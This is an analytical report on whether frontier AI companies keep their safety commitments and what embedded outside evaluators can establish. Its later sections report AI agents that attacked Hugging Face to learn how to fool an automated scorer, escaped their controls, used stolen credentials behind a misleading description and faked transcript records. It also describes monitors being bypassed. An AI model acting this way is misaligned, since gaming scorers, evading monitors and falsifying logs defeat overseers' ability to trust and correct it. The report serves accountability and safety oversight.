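Frontier AI companies commonly promise to publish a system card at launch, to add safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability, and to pause development if they can't make a model safe enough. Outsiders can check some of these promises much more fully than others.

### Publishing a system card

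OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its test results for major deployments and its reasons for releasing the model. Launches are public, so anyone can check whether a report is on the company's website that day. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), for example, carries the date of the model's release.

xAI did worse in July 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI's draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August. The company could reply that a draft is not yet a promise, but outsiders could see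 exactly what had changed and when.

It is much harder to tell whether a published report is complete. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property, and readers can't know about an unfavourable test that a company left out. But since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a report by the time a new frontier model goes on sale, and a large developer that doesn't can be fined.

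### Adding safeguards at a threshold

OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company itself decides whether a model has reached "High" capability. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results and other evidence and makes a recommendation, which senior management can reject. Outsiders normally learn that a model has reached "High" capability only when OpenAI announces it.

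What was promised is also vague. OpenAI's framework does not make clear how much assurance would be enough, according to the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety report on the model of that name, illustrates the problem. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for ways around a monitor that blocks dangerous requests about hacking. They found six methods that worked on every example they tried and 14 more that worked on most of them. The UK AI Security Institute developed such a method in only about ten hours, though the method required repeated attempts.

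OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it could still detect and ban attackers who got past the monitor. It may have been right, and it deserves credit for publishing the failures. But the results don't show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because it never said how many successful attacks would be too many.

### Pausing development

OpenAI also promises to halt further development of a model with "Critical" capability, the level above High, until it has specified suitable safeguards. Outsiders can't see whether a training run has stopped, and they may disagree about what has to stop, because "further development" could mean all work on the model or only its training.

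OpenAI has disclosed that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an incident on September 20, 2026, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. A model in training had used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited internet access. The company has since built a control room that can stop research models from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. The public has to take OpenAI's word for these figures, because confirming them would require access to its systems or records.

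A company could make a training pause easier to check by naming the test result that would trigger it, publishing that result within a week, and letting an outsider confirm when training stopped and resumed.

| Promise | Is the act specific? | Can outsiders see the trigger? | Who holds the evidence? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system card at launch | Mostly | Yes | The public, except for anything the company leaves out | Criticism; in California, a possible fine |
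| Safeguards at a threshold | Often not | Usually only if the company announces it | The company and any testers it admits | Criticism; a possible fine if the promise is legally binding |
| A pause in development | Sometimes | Rarely | The company | The same, unless the company changes the promise first |

### Grading the frameworks

In a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues graded the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. At least two other researchers reviewed every score.

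Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. Most of the 12 companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, since a company that matched the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores are low partly because companies were measured against practices from aviation and nuclear power, industries that have had decades to develop them. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

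Their findings about wording matter more than the ranking for judging whether a commitment was kept. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing, and often don't make clear who has the final say. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and without a defined limit, the public can hardly tell whether a company has exceeded it.

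Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks because these are formal commitments to continuing practices, while a system card may describe something a company did once. Companies also differ greatly in how much else they publish, so grading other documents could have favoured the larger ones. The drawback is that a company can score well by making detailed promises and ignoring them, or score badly despite careful work that its framework doesn't describe. Meta, for instance, scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because its written commitments were more explicit. But AI Lab Watch, which also considers conduct, had rated Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%.

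### Did OpenAI break the law with GPT-5.3-Codex?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

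OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The table requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had gone ahead with deployment without them.

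OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. The table mentions the combination of cyber capability and long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column that lists the required safeguards. In the safety report for the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

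The critics have the better argument about the wording, because anyone checking what OpenAI had to do would read the list of requirements, and it contains no such condition. Another table gives OpenAI's reading some support, though. It requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models with both long-range autonomy and a High capability, which would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough by itself.

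Even on OpenAI's reading, the facts are uncertain. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work.

OpenAI's safety report contains evidence for both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But in a test by Irregular, an outside security company, it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI therefore had some basis for its conclusion, though not a strong one.

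OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use could not prevent harm well enough to meet its standard for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the critics read the framework correctly, OpenAI probably broke its commitment. The company told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public couldn't tell whether anyone with the power to settle the question was examining it.

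### Reaching "Critical" before updating the framework

Soon after the July attack on Hugging Face, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several experts thought the models involved had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's framework. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of the models until it had specified suitable safeguards.

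A model can qualify as Critical in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading would cover the Hugging Face attack, but he acknowledged that the flaws might not have been severe enough. That doubt applies only to the first test. On the second, OpenAI could have argued that the strategy wasn't new or that the targets weren't well defended. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question and said it would publish a technical report after its review.

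Johnston also returned to the February dispute. He asked where the safeguards for autonomous models were, since the models had reportedly worked by themselves for days. If OpenAI could avoid those safeguards by arguing that a test doesn't count as large-scale internal deployment, its framework would have a serious gap.

On August 18, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and slower development in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and that the company's new monitoring would use about 20% more computing power. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and designated Astra as Critical on September 1. Not For Private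 Gain pointed out that the company had still not updated the framework.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise to halt. It had paused some training and testing, and it described safeguards for Astra such as isolated test environments and better protection for the model's weights. The framework doesn't say where OpenAI has to specify its safeguards, so the company could argue that it had met the condition before it resumed. Outsiders can't judge that claim without knowing what standard the safeguards had to meet.

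OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but a framework is supposed to settle the safeguards before a company needs them, so Not For Private Gain fairly objects that OpenAI was improvising.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its 2025 framework by early December, nearly 20 months after the last one. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an OpenAI post from November 18, describes several new practices: training frontier models without live internet access, requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and preparing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. These sound like improvements, but OpenAI writes only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, whereas the 2025 framework makes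 the group responsible for assessing capabilities and safeguards.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and lists several differences:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
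|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | OpenAI will halt development until it has specified safeguards | No such commitment |
| Outside input | OpenAI will work with outside testers in some circumstances | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses threats, capabilities and safeguards | No such assigned role |
| Internal models | Covered | Mostly left out |

OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI chose in 2025 to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework.

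According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework. If that is the only document California can enforce this way, OpenAI could break its promise to halt at Critical without breaching the framework. A company has an understandable reason to keep voluntary commitments separate from binding ones, since it might promise less if breaking any commitment could lead to a fine. But the public then has to work out which promises are binding, and the strictest promises may be voluntary.

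The Preparedness Framework can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk in any document. A company that kept advertising a promise it did not intend to keep could therefore violate the ban.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic openly dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and described the change as a way to avoid slowing development.

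The argument for this condition is serious. If a careful company stops alone while equally capable competitors continue, the world may get the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful companies. The company that stopped would also lose money and influence it could have used for safety research. On this view, a pause helps only if the company is far enough ahead to use the extra time, or if its competitors stop too.

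The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments". The new condition removes the old pledge in a close race, when it mattered most because pausing would set the company back. If every company waits for a comfortable lead, none may ever pause. The condition is also hard to check. Anthropic's lead depends partly on models its competitors haven't released, so even Anthropic may not know how large the lead is.

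OpenAI also has a clause about competitors, but with more conditions, which would give outsiders something to check. The company may lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

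Anthropic did not break its pledge by rewriting it, because a company breaks a promise by acting against the version in force at the time. No public evidence shows that Anthropic passed a point where the old version required a pause. Rewriting a promise is more honest than secretly breaking it, since everyone can see the change and object. It can also be sensible if the company has learned that the old commitment was badly designed. But people who relied on the pledge lose its protection either way, and a promise does little to restrain a company that can withdraw it as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

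OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute falls between the two. The company left the framework's text unchanged but said in its report on the model that the text meant something narrower than many readers had thought. The public will find this harder to follow than a new version, because someone who reads only the framework won't see the explanation.

Companies could make it easier to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a safety commitment. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies record each change and the reason for it. A company could also announce weaker terms several months before they take effect, and keep applying the old terms to any model it had already begun to train.

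### When the law enforces the text

SB 53 mainly changes the consequences of breaking a safety commitment. The attorney general can take a large developer to court for not following its published framework, and the state can demand evidence that journalists would not get. Kodama and Chen point out that companies' published descriptions of how they protect model weights have also become binding.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but it is still unclear what counts as one violation. If a company used a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard, a court might count a single violation and impose at most $1 million. If it counted each day separately, the maximum would be $100 million. A company that expected to earn $50 million by skipping the safeguard would have a good financial reason to obey only if the court counted each day.

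A company can also rewrite its framework. If a large developer makes a material change, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. This should prevent quiet changes, but the company doesn't need the state to approve its justification. Johnston said the law sets a low floor because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

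The best-known enforcement case so far, California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not appear to depend on a breach of a safety framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked in August for a stronger SB 53. The attack had not triggered any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

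The gap exists because the law requires companies to report only a short list of incidents. They have 15 days to report incidents such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control, or a model deceptively undermining its developer's controls. OpenAI's agents escaped their controls, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the company could argue that the agents used technical exploits rather than deception. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal, which would require companies to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security.

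The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. Those reports go to the European AI Office, so they may help officials check a commitment while the public learns nothing. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require more detailed frameworks than California does, and will give companies 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

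## What can outside auditors and embedded evaluators establish?

Many of the facts needed to check a safety commitment are in a company's internal records. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for instance, an auditor with access to those records could have found out when OpenAI's staff began using the model, which safeguards were running at the time and who decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Both sides would then have been arguing about the same facts, although the auditor could not have settled what OpenAI's safety framework meant.

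An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, after Dario Amodei called for them in a September essay.

### What inside access adds

Customers see only the finished model and its answers. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it also had access to the model's raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. A tester who has only the public model may not be able to tell whether the model can't carry out a cyberattack or just refuses to.

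An evaluator embedded in a company can also find out who knew what, and when, from logs of what a model did and from staff messages, test results and approvals. At OpenAI, those records could show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the warning signs before the July attack on Hugging Face.

Private interviews can fill gaps in the records, since an engineer may describe a rushed test more frankly when her manager isn't in the room. METR proposed on October 14 that developers allow such interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR also asked for timely publication of assessments and openness about redactions and limits on access.

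### Testing, reviewing, investigating and auditing

People use the word "audit" loosely for several kinds of work, which answer different questions.

| Work | Question | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model itself | Whether the company acts on the results |
| Reviewing a risk report | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | The report, unpublished drafts, underlying data | Dangers the company left out |
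| Investigating an incident | What happened, and why? | Logs, transcripts, interviews | How often similar things happen |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company do what it promised or what the law required? | Dated records of decisions and safeguards | Whether the promise was strict enough |

Testing needs the least cooperation from developers, and sometimes none. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments, three of which METR did without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone could download. For a closed model, the developer sets the terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, but that freedom matters less if the company can then stop them from publishing.

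In a risk report, a company sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research, and judged that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detailed questions, and thought the answers revealed little about the overall risk. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. An outsider with only the published report could have made some of these criticisms, but METR was also able to review the changes Anthropic planned in response.

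A reviewer still depends on the company for most of the evidence. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, METR (2025) saw an unredacted draft and some further evidence. It acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

None of the 22 titles on METR's list describes a compliance audit. In such an audit, the auditor would check dated records to see whether a company kept a promise, such as applying the safeguards OpenAI's framework requires at the High level. This is the work most relevant to accountability, but if the promise is vague, even an auditor with full access can't determine whether the company kept it.

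### METR inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

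METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only of customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, which are largely off limits to METR anyway. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can describe what kind of information is missing and question the decision publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the information.

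The right to comment on redactions matters because readers can't tell whether a blacked-out line contains a customer's name or the report's most important finding. If METR writes that Anthropic removed something essential to the report's conclusions, readers will know to be suspicious, and Anthropic will be under pressure to explain why.

The permitted redactions are reasonable but could cover important evidence. CNA reports that disputes between evaluators and companies often arise because information can be both a trade secret and relevant to a model's risks. OpenAI's Astra is an example. A model's architecture partly determines whether people can still read its reasoning. If Anthropic adopted a similar technique, METR might notice that the model had become harder to monitor without being allowed to learn or publish why.

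Legal privilege could be a bigger problem after an incident. Companies often ask lawyers to lead the internal investigation, and communications with those lawyers may then be privileged. METR would still have the logs, which don't become privileged just because a lawyer reads them. But it might not see what managers told the lawyers about who had ignored a warning.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

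- At the lowest, evaluators answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the middle, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly.
- At the highest, they have access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Readers need to know which tier an "external review" of Anthropic comes from. A favourable review from the lowest tier is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked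 an unfavourable one.

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Amodei had already publicly promised embedded evaluators, which probably strengthened METR's position.

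METR had published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report by November 5, according to its list of updates, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. It is too early to know how the arrangement will work when METR finds something that Anthropic badly wants to keep secret.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced a smaller exercise a week after Anthropic. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal AI agents. METR says they found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". METR had also found some in a similar test at Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell from these results which company's monitoring is better, because a skilled attacker will usually find some way around a new security system, and the two teams may have looked at different things.

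The Wall Street Journal reports that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. OpenAI may have had a good reason. A detailed description of an unfixed vulnerability would help an attacker, and might teach a future model to avoid detection if the text were in its training data. But that reason mostly no longer applies once OpenAI fixes the problem. OpenAI could address the remaining suspicion about the redactions by agreeing to a date on which METR may publish the rest, as security researchers commonly do with software companies.

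OpenAI's pilot examined one system for three weeks, so it provides little evidence of how the company makes decisions. The programme OpenAI launched in November is broader, but Apollo Research's terms restrict which employees its evaluators can talk to without involving OpenAI. Anthropic says its staff can speak to METR much more freely. This difference may matter more than the number of evaluators, because an employee who has seen a problem can save an evaluator weeks of searching.

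### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is the most detailed published example of what outsiders can learn from inside access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and promised on July 29 that the two would publish their terms and scope along with their findings (OpenAI, 2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) did so four weeks later in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

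The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August. On the first return visit, they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had put together the data. On the second, they received a fuller set of transcripts because they had complained in a draft that the earlier set was incomplete. OpenAI deserves some credit, since it could have let them publish with the incomplete set.

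They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw reasoning. They also spoke to OpenAI's staff. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and they missed a small share of the agents' communication, some of which took place on other message boards. They also could not run experiments on the internal model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

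#### What they could conclude

Wijk and colleagues' most useful finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. This finding differed from The Decoder's July report, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym.

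To prevent a repeat, a company should therefore put removing impossible tasks ahead of protecting the answers better. Impossible tasks were usually what led agents to look for ways to cheat, so better protection would not have removed their main reason for the attack.

The researchers also used the transcripts to reconstruct how the agents organised themselves. One agent directed much of the work on cheating and, while it was active, sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

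Some agents tried to falsify the records the investigators were using. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, contained faked outputs, but all the fakes the team saw were easily noticed tests. The team found no case in which an agent had managed to alter the original source of the transcripts. Future investigators may not be able to assume that the source is intact, so companies need logs that their models can't reach.

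Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compares METR and Redwood's report on their investigation with OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day. OpenAI's 37-page report includes none of the agents' messages, while METR and Redwood's 91-page report quotes both messages and reasoning. Even though OpenAI controlled the redactions, the outside team disclosed a good deal that OpenAI had not volunteered.

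#### What they could not conclude

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration between June 26 and July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The team could not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned fixes.

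The report therefore provides strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about what people at OpenAI did. Readers can't learn from it who decided to resume the tests on July 7, whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier warnings, or whether the attack could happen again. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate some of its other findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. But the public gets less evidence from a consultant who privately confirms a client's account than from an investigator who publishes findings.

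The three researchers also had only six days to review more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the AI agent analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that it had understated the problem deliberately. Even so, a future team should probably check its results with a model from a different developer.

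#### How much OpenAI controlled the text

OpenAI had agreed that the researchers could publish the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the rest appear as paraphrases or not at all. The researchers state at the top of the public version that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust their judgement on this, though the statement carries some weight because it would be embarrassing to retract.

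The researchers also edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI's feedback. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their choices while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but this worry would tend to push the wording in OpenAI's favour, so the report's criticisms are more likely to be too mild than too harsh.

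### Who controls the evaluator?

METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free computing credits. It used about $400,000 of credits in the Hugging Face investigation. That is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in funding commitments METR raised in the six months to August, so the credits alone probably don't do much to win METR's goodwill. METR depends far more on access, which only the companies can give it.

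A company can also withdraw access. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without any note. The companies received a draft for information a week before publication, but METR did not ask them to approve the final report.

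No published account of Anthropic's arrangement with METR mentions a minimum term. If Anthropic can end the arrangement at will, it might accept the bad publicity of doing so to avoid a more damaging report. A two-year contract with six months' notice and a guaranteed right to publish a final report would make METR's position much safer.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, which experts told Reuters was a concern. A company could prefer assessors who rarely find anything wrong. There is some evidence that Anthropic did not do this, since METR publicly found Anthropic's February report inadequate and still got more access five months later. Other evaluators may notice that METR kept its place despite the criticism, but they may also suspect that a smaller organisation would be treated worse, because METR is unusually well known and hard to replace.

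Someone other than the chief executive could choose the evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they would be better placed than its managers to pick an evaluator and insist on keeping it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could play a similar role, though its members have closer ties to the business.

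The people who evaluate frontier AI companies often know the people who run them. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, also worked at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt moved from Redwood to METR after working on the Hugging Face investigation. A researcher who hopes for a job at a company next year has a reason to avoid criticizing it now. Few people have the skills for this work, so banning moves between evaluators and companies would leave hardly anyone to do it, but a waiting period would help. US law already prevents an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

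Companies also have a security reason to be careful about which evaluators they let in. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators who want to see more of a company's secrets will need security close to the company's own.

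### Are six people enough?

Anthropic compared its arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but argued in Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and he expected METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

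The numbers are less lopsided than he suggests. In 2012, the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, told the Senate that the agency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. The bank had around 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 per examiner. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or about 900 per METR evaluator. However, Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and AI agents can produce logs much faster than people can read them, so the number of employees understates how much there is to check. The examiners at JPMorgan also did not prevent its traders from losing more than $6 billion that year.

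Six people can establish quite a lot by sampling. If they read 300 randomly chosen records of agents' activity and find no serious problem, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the records contain one. But if there are a million records, nearly 10,000 could still contain serious problems, and a single one might matter more than all the rest. Sampling works well for checking habits, such as whether staff usually follow a procedure, but it can easily miss rare disasters, so METR needs employees to tell it where to look for those.

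The bank comparison fails more clearly on legal power. A national bank can't turn its examiners away, choose which records they see or end the examination. Examiners can question the bank's officers under oath, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. National banks also pay fees that fund this supervision, which suggests that who pays examiners matters less than who controls their appointment. Anthropic, by contrast, can withhold whole categories of information from METR, and METR can't order the company to do anything.

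METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, which its depositors had no right to see. An ideal evaluator would have both the examiners' right of entry and METR's freedom to publish.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

METR has so far had access only with companies' consent. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with the White House to undergo independent evaluations, UA.News reported. The agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

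The accord may be most useful for Google, Meta and xAI, which have announced nothing comparable to Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Journalists and shareholders can now ask each company who its auditor is. The accord's usefulness depends heavily on the kind of auditor they appoint, because an external reviewer may still need permission to publish. One way to judge the auditors is against AEF-1, a voluntary standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, which METR (2025) helped to write.

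US law currently requires little outside auditing of AI developers. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. By then, models will probably have changed so much that auditors will need methods nobody has tried yet, which is a good reason to learn from voluntary arrangements now.

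Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should check AI systems. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models get some protection from lawsuits over harm. That protection would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny, though they might still pick the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which might help with that problem.

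The European Union has the strongest powers. Companies that sign its Code of Practice must normally have independent outside evaluators assess their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The European AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts, and can demand access to the source code. The European Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are the closest existing equivalent to a bank examination, but they mainly cover models and compliance with the AI Act, and the AI Office has no staff permanently stationed inside any company.

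Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers of frontier models to submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government would license these organisations, so it could remove any that were too lenient. The bill would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, so Illinois's audits might never begin.

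Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who is leading the effort, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with others for a vote in December. If the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, Illinois's audit requirement will stay in place.
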